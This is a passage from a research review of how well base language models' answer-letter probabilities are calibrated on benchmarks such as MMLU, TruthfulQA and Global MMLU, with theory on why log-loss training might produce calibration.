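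Testing calibration on the reviewed questions, published as MMLU-Redux, could settle part of this. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found that accuracies and model rankings changed in several subjects when it used these questions, but it did not test calibration. Small samples would again be a problem, because MMLU-Redux has only 100 questions for each of its 57 subjects. Automatic checking cannot yet replace manual review. The best system tested, Claude 3 Opus with access to retrieved documents, reached an F2 score of 41.9%, which gives more weight to finding faulty questions than to avoiding false alarms. Discarding every question on which a strong model confidently disagrees with the key would also discard the model's real mistakes and make it look better calibrated than it is.

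### TruthfulQA, QuALITY and LogiQA

Kadavath and colleagues report that large base models can be well calibrated on MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and LogiQA, which test different skills. They drew a separate calibration curve for each benchmark, using the same lettered format for all four.

TruthfulQA is the most demanding of these tests for calibration. Larger models might do worse on its misconception questions because they learn more of what people write. Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline when the prompt listed the options before the model chose. The largest model's good calibration curve on TruthfulQA means that, on average, it didn't greatly overestimate the probability that popular errors were correct. The pooled curve could still hide a group of misconceptions to which the model gave high probability.

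LogiQA provides weaker evidence. Kadavath and colleagues describe its logic problems as difficult for language models, so near-uniform guesses could produce much of the good calibration. QuALITY differs because a calibrated model has to judge how well it has understood the passage in the prompt as well as what it remembers from training.

### Accuracy and calibration across BIG-bench tasks

Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against rescaled accuracy for every BIG-bench task and found no noticeable correlation. This suggests that a model's accuracy on a task does not indicate how far to trust its probabilities there.

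This doesn't prove that accuracy and calibration are unrelated, because several effects could hide a link. A model can't be very overconfident on tasks where it makes few mistakes, and it can have a low ECE on tasks where its accuracy is low if it assigns nearly equal probabilities to the options. If both happen, calibration error will be largest on tasks with middling accuracy, and a simple correlation would miss this pattern. BIG-bench tasks also vary widely in size, and calibration errors measured on small tasks are noisy, which would obscure any relationship.

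Even so, the result is a reason not to use accuracy in place of a calibration test. A base model that scores 80% on a new set of questions may be well calibrated on them or badly overconfident, and only a reliability curve for those questions can show which.

### Questions with up to ten options

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to as little as 10%. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration results on MMLU-Pro, but all four models it tests are instruction-tuned.

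*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes base models. It uses MMLU-ProX, a version of MMLU-Pro in 29 languages, and reports each model's accuracy, ECE and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when the probability is split equally among four options.

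The entropy sets a lower limit on confidence. If a model's average entropy is $H$ bits, its average confidence must be at least $2^{-H}$, and its top-choice ECE must be at least the difference between that confidence and its accuracy. Two of the three results break this rule:

| Base model on MMLU-ProX | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Lowest possible confidence | Lowest possible ECE | Reported ECE |
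|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.7% | 1.361 | 38.9% | 0.252 | 0.040 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 1.498 | 35.4% | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2% | 0.391 | 76.3% | 0.571 | 0.143 |

The reported ECEs would be easier to reconcile with the entropies if they were computed over all options, because the same errors would be divided among more cases. But Huang and colleagues define ECE by the top choice, and their results on four-option questions fit that definition. Llama 3.1 8B was extremely overconfident on MMLU-ProX if the entropies are right, but its calibration error was moderate if the ECEs are right. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is correct, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about how base models handle ten options.

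### Languages

Huang and colleagues' results on Global MMLU, which has translations of MMLU into 42 languages, don't have this problem. Every language has the same 14,000 or so questions with four options. Chance contributes at most about 0.01 to the ECE, and differences in subject matter can't explain differences between languages. The table gives accuracy and top-choice ECE for the base models:

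| Language | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1%, 0.032 | 57.6%, 0.022 | 60.3%, 0.020 |
| Spanish | 38.1%, 0.042 | 48.9%, 0.021 | 52.5%, 0.023 |
| Filipino | 37.3%, 0.046 | 39.3%, 0.019 | 45.4%, 0.028 |
| Arabic | 32.9%, 0.055 | 30.5%, 0.060 | 45.3%, 0.025 |
| Bengali | 30.1%, 0.069 | 27.7%, 0.070 | 37.5%, 0.027 |
| Amharic | 26.8%, 0.071 | 25.6%, 0.072 | 29.2%, 0.055 |
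| Average of all 42 | 32.6%, 0.051 | 35.4%, 0.041 | 43.1%, 0.023 |

Calibration worsens much less than accuracy when the language changes. Llama 3.1 8B is 23 percentage points less accurate in Bengali than in English, but its ECE rises by only 0.007, so its confidence must have fallen almost as much as its accuracy. Mistral 7B is slightly better calibrated in Filipino than in English, even though it is 18 points less accurate.

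Calibration errors are clearly larger when accuracy is close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. In Amharic, Mistral is barely above that level and has an ECE of 0.072. Spreading its probability evenly over the options would have given an ECE close to zero. Mistral's confidence in its top choice can't fall below 0.25, so underconfidence can't account for most of the error. The model must favour some options without good reason, as it would if it were biased towards particular answer letters.

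The smaller Pythia models showed a similar pattern and were overconfident on English questions they couldn't answer. In both cases, the base model's probabilities spread out as its accuracy falls, but not far enough when its accuracy is close to chance.

The comparison between languages could depend on whether Huang and colleagues scored the option letters or the full text of the options, and their description fits both. They scored the options by perplexity, a measure based on the average probability per token, and rescaled the scores to sum to 1. Llama's English accuracy of 60.3% is close to the 61% to 64% that *Mind the Gap* measured with letters, which makes letters more likely. If they scored full texts, some of the difference between languages could come from tokenization, because tokenizers often split words in less common scripts into many more pieces.

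The translated questions inherit wrong answer keys from the English originals, and translation may add new faults. Wrong keys penalize confident answers most, so the inherited ones should inflate calibration error more in English than in Amharic. The true calibration gap between the two languages may therefore be somewhat wider than the table shows.

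## Why next-token training could produce calibrated answer letters

Pretraining never grades a base model on exam questions, yet several base models give answer letters probabilities that closely match their accuracy. One explanation is that the training objective itself rewards calibration. It rests on four premises:

1. On average, the training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies.
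2. If a simple adjustment of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has already found it.
3. The training text contains lettered exam questions with their answers.
4. Benchmark questions resemble those exam questions closely enough for the calibration to carry over.

The first is a mathematical fact, while the other three are claims about real models and real text.

### Log loss and true frequencies

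Pretraining minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position in the text, the loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that questions of a certain kind are followed by B a share $p$ of the time and by another letter otherwise. If the model always gives B a probability of $q$, its average loss and the slope of that loss are

$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

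The slope is negative while $q$ is below $p$ and positive once $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $q=p$. With $p=0.7$, the average loss is:

| Probability given to B | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper". The squared error in the Brier score is also proper, but an exam mark is not. A model that earns one point per correct answer and picks B with probability $q$ scores an average of $0.3+0.4q$ points here, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Reinforcement learning rewards models in much the same way, so it does not favor keeping $q$ at 0.7.

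The calculation describes the best possible predictor. Real models are limited in size, and their loss never gets near the minimum, so the first premise alone doesn't imply that they are calibrated.

### Adjustments that training should have found

Calibration requires much less than the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities could lower its expected loss. If a model gives a group of answers a probability of 0.80 and 60% of them are right, replacing each 0.80 with 0.60 lowers the loss by about 0.105 per answer. This correction requires no new knowledge about the questions, so a model that knows little can still be calibrated.

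The same point can be made with logits. If a researcher adds a small amount $s$ to the logit of the chosen letter on every question in a group, the average loss initially changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=0} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If a model assigns 80% probability to its top answer letters but only 60% of them are correct, it can reduce its average next-token loss by lowering the logits of those letters. At each confidence level, the slope of the average loss with respect to the top letter's logit equals confidence minus accuracy. If the slope is zero at every level, accuracy equals confidence and the top-choice reliability curve lies on the diagonal.

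A neural network can't easily carry out every conceivable adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues also study smooth ones, which treat similar probabilities similarly. Let $G$ be the most that a smooth adjustment of the logits could lower the log loss. Their bound on the calibration error, measured with a smoothed relative of the ECE, is

$$\text{calibration error} \le \sqrt{G/2}$$

If the loss can still be reduced by 0.001 per answer, the error can be at most 0.022. The remaining reduction in loss must be ten times smaller to lower that limit to 0.007.

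The theorem covers predictions with two possible outcomes and measures the loss on the whole population of cases, not just the training examples. It also assumes that no simple adjustment to the predictions would lower the loss much. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a deep network could make such an adjustment with a few more layers, so a well-trained one has probably made it already. They call their conjecture about the training algorithm "informal and speculative".

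Minimising the log loss may not produce calibrated predictions when the assumption fails. Logistic regression, for example, minimises the log loss but can only fit an S-shaped curve. Błasiok and colleagues construct data on which the best such curve is badly miscalibrated, although a constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. Overfitting can also violate the assumption. Earlier image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, but their loss on new images was still easy to reduce. Many language models read most of their training text only once, so their loss on that text is close to their loss on new text.

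Another difficulty is that answer letters are a tiny part of the training text. If one token in a million were an answer letter, removing 20 points of overconfidence on all of them would lower the average training loss by about one ten-millionth. Training might still make the adjustment, since each answer letter pushes the model in the same direction, but the theorem doesn't establish how rare a kind of text can be before training fails to correct overconfidence on it.

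### Exam questions in the training text

Hendrycks and colleagues took MMLU's questions from free websites, so similar pages could easily end up in a model's training text. Some developers also add exam questions on purpose. *YuLan* (2024), which introduces an open language model, describes adding Chinese exam questions to the pretraining data to teach the multiple-choice format. These questions were a relatively small part of the data, but the model's developers credit them with better results on several benchmarks. They don't discuss calibration.

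The questions help calibration only if the correct letter appears where the model can connect it with the question. If a web page prints its answers in a separate key, the model has to predict a string such as "14. B" long after question 14. If the page has no answers, the model can learn the format of the questions but gets no feedback on the letters.

Small models also need a lot of text to learn the lettered format. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, models below about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters often struggle with lettered options, though longer training helps. When the same benchmark is scored on the text of the answers, accuracy levels off much earlier in training. Answering by letter therefore seems to require a skill that models learn slowly from ordinary text.

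### From training text to a benchmark

A model can be calibrated on its training text as a whole but miscalibrated on exam questions, because errors on different kinds of text can cancel out. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, adds that for calibration to hold on several kinds of text at once, the model has to be able to tell them apart, so that it can adjust its probabilities separately for each. A list of options followed by "Answer:" is easy to recognise, but recognising it helps only if pretraining included enough text of that kind.

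Zhu and colleagues tested the Pythia models on text held out from the Pile, the collection used to train them, by sampling positions and checking whether the most probable next token was correct. All eight sizes had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the ECE fell early in training and then stayed low while accuracy continued to rise. But on MMLU, the small models were clearly worse calibrated than the large ones, so good calibration on ordinary text didn't guarantee calibrated answer letters.

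The resemblance between benchmark and training questions is harder to measure. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) compared MMLU with entrance exam questions that models were unlikely to have seen. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result, Claude 3 Opus scored 0.78 on a subset of MMLU and 0.79 on the new exam. The paper suggests that the new questions may have been somewhat easier, or that the models had seen variations of them because exams repeat questions from year to year. Recurring questions would support the fourth premise. But the comparison covers only accuracy, and Claude 3 Opus is a post-trained model.

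### Answer keys and truth

Even if all four premises hold, the model would be calibrated to answer keys, which are sometimes wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that a training corpus inevitably contains "errors and half-truths". If 5% of the keys for some kind of question are wrong in unpredictable ways, the log loss is lowest when the model assigns the true answer a probability of 0.95, even if it could work out the answer with certainty. If many websites have copied the same wrong key, the loss is lowest when the model is confident in that error, which would count as good calibration on a benchmark with the same key.

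Calibration is harder to explain on questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to differ from the training distribution, so miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the options had letters. One possible reason is that an exam format leads a model to predict what an answer key would contain, whereas a casual question leads it to predict what people usually write. That explanation hasn't been established, and good calibration on TruthfulQA is also consistent with the theory.

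### Predictions for open-ended answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers. They sample 50 responses to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Their mechanism has three steps:

- They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when a certain kind of adjustment can't lower its loss. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every response in the largest group by an amount that depends on the model's confidence.
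- They assume that pretraining has already found every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.
- They argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can estimate, before it begins to write, how likely its response is to fall in each group. They prove a related result, which is that a small circuit added to such a model could carry it out.

According to the theory, a base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict its own answers. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key because the answers don't have to be correct.

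The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples.

| Setting | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, answering in a phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
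| Base models, reasoning step by step on mathematics | May be miscalibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | May be miscalibrated | Often overconfident |

Only the first prediction could have been clearly refuted, because the theory allows calibration in the other two settings but doesn't require it. Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration because a model usually can't predict its final answer before doing the reasoning. To test this idea more closely, researchers trained small LoRA adapters to predict the final answers of five Qwen 2.5 base models directly from the question. Calibration was worst where the answers were hardest to predict, mainly with step-by-step reasoning.

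Reinforcement learning and preference training may worsen calibration because they don't minimise the log loss. In one Mistral 7B family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with the log loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were badly overconfident after reinforcement learning, but that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. This fits the explanation, because the log loss would have penalised an error that such a simple adjustment could correct.

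Other results fit the theory less well. Zhu et al. and Tan et al. both found that most of the calibration loss appeared after instruction tuning, before any reinforcement learning. When He et al. trained Llama 1 13B on correct letters with the log loss, it became overconfident on MMLU. This could still be consistent with the theory, because the training questions were about duplicate Quora questions and MMLU is a different distribution. But every base model tested on a benchmark has the same gap between training and test data.

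Nakkiran and colleagues tested only open-ended questions, so applying their results to answer letters is an inference. They treat multiple choice as a special case and cite earlier studies for it, including those by Kadavath and Zhu, but those results were known before the theory, so they are weaker support than a new test would be. The inference is reasonable in one respect, because an answer letter is a single token and the model's distribution over answers is its next-token distribution. Letters also avoid the errors that build up in longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) found that models' uncertainty drifts away from their log loss on human text as they write more, at a similar rate in small and large models.

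### Where base models fail

Results from unfamiliar formats fit this argument best. In ordinary text, "Answer:" is often followed by words rather than a letter, so giving the letters a low total probability is a reasonable next-token forecast, even though it makes the model look underconfident. *Mind the Gap* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has lower ECE when the space and letter are tokenized together, as they usually are, which is also consistent with the argument.

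The tendency to avoid "none of the above" could also come from the training text, if that option is rarely correct in real exams. However, 20 solved examples didn't correct it in Anthropic's models. A fairer test of the argument would use questions that originally included "none of the above", where a calibrated base model should give that option the right probability.

Small models are harder to explain. The theory doesn't depend on model size, and Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on open-ended questions even below a billion parameters. Yet the small Pythia models were overconfident on MMLU, even though spreading their probability evenly would have lowered their loss. This is probably because they hadn't learned to connect letters with options and because lettered questions were too rare in the Pile to correct the error. If either explanation is right, the second premise holds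 only for common kinds of text.

Letter bias also casts doubt on the premise that next-token training removes errors a simple adjustment could fix, since lowering one letter's logit by a fixed amount is about as simple as adjustments get. Uneven answer keys in the training text might justify some preference, but Zheng and colleagues found that models of the same family, trained on the same text, favoured different letters. Errors in individual subjects raise a similar question, since Li and colleagues could apparently predict part of them from the topic.

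### The choice of prompt as a rival explanation

Good calibration could instead result from how researchers choose their prompts. Brackets, spaces and solved examples can raise or lower a model's confidence. If researchers try enough formats, the model's confidence may match its accuracy in one of them by chance. Kadavath and colleagues tried several formats and describe the one they used as "favorable".

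Prompt selection is a limited explanation for good calibration. Choosing a prompt, like choosing a temperature, can bring average confidence close to average accuracy on one benchmark. It is less likely to align a whole reliability curve, or to do so on several benchmarks with the same format. Kadavath and colleagues found such alignment across several benchmarks using one format. *Mapping from Meaning* found that combining answers to several paraphrases of a question didn't substantially improve the calibration of the Llama 2 base model, which was already well calibrated on individual wordings. But rewording a question is a smaller change than switching from answer letters to full answer text.

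Both explanations imply that some prompts will give better calibration than others, but only the training explanation implies that researchers could identify those prompts in advance. If training is responsible, formats that are common in the training text should give lower calibration errors, which researchers could check with models whose training text is public, such as Pythia. If prompt selection is responsible, a format's frequency should make no difference, and a prompt chosen on one benchmark should lose much of its advantage on another.

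Such a comparison needs a list of prompts fixed beforehand and results for all of them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* has a suitable design because it measures calibration separately for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, whereas most studies of prompt sensitivity measure only accuracy. A more expensive test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether their training text includes lettered exam questions. If the argument from training is right, the model trained without those questions would have worse calibrated letter probabilities, even after rescaling and with the best prompt researchers could find.
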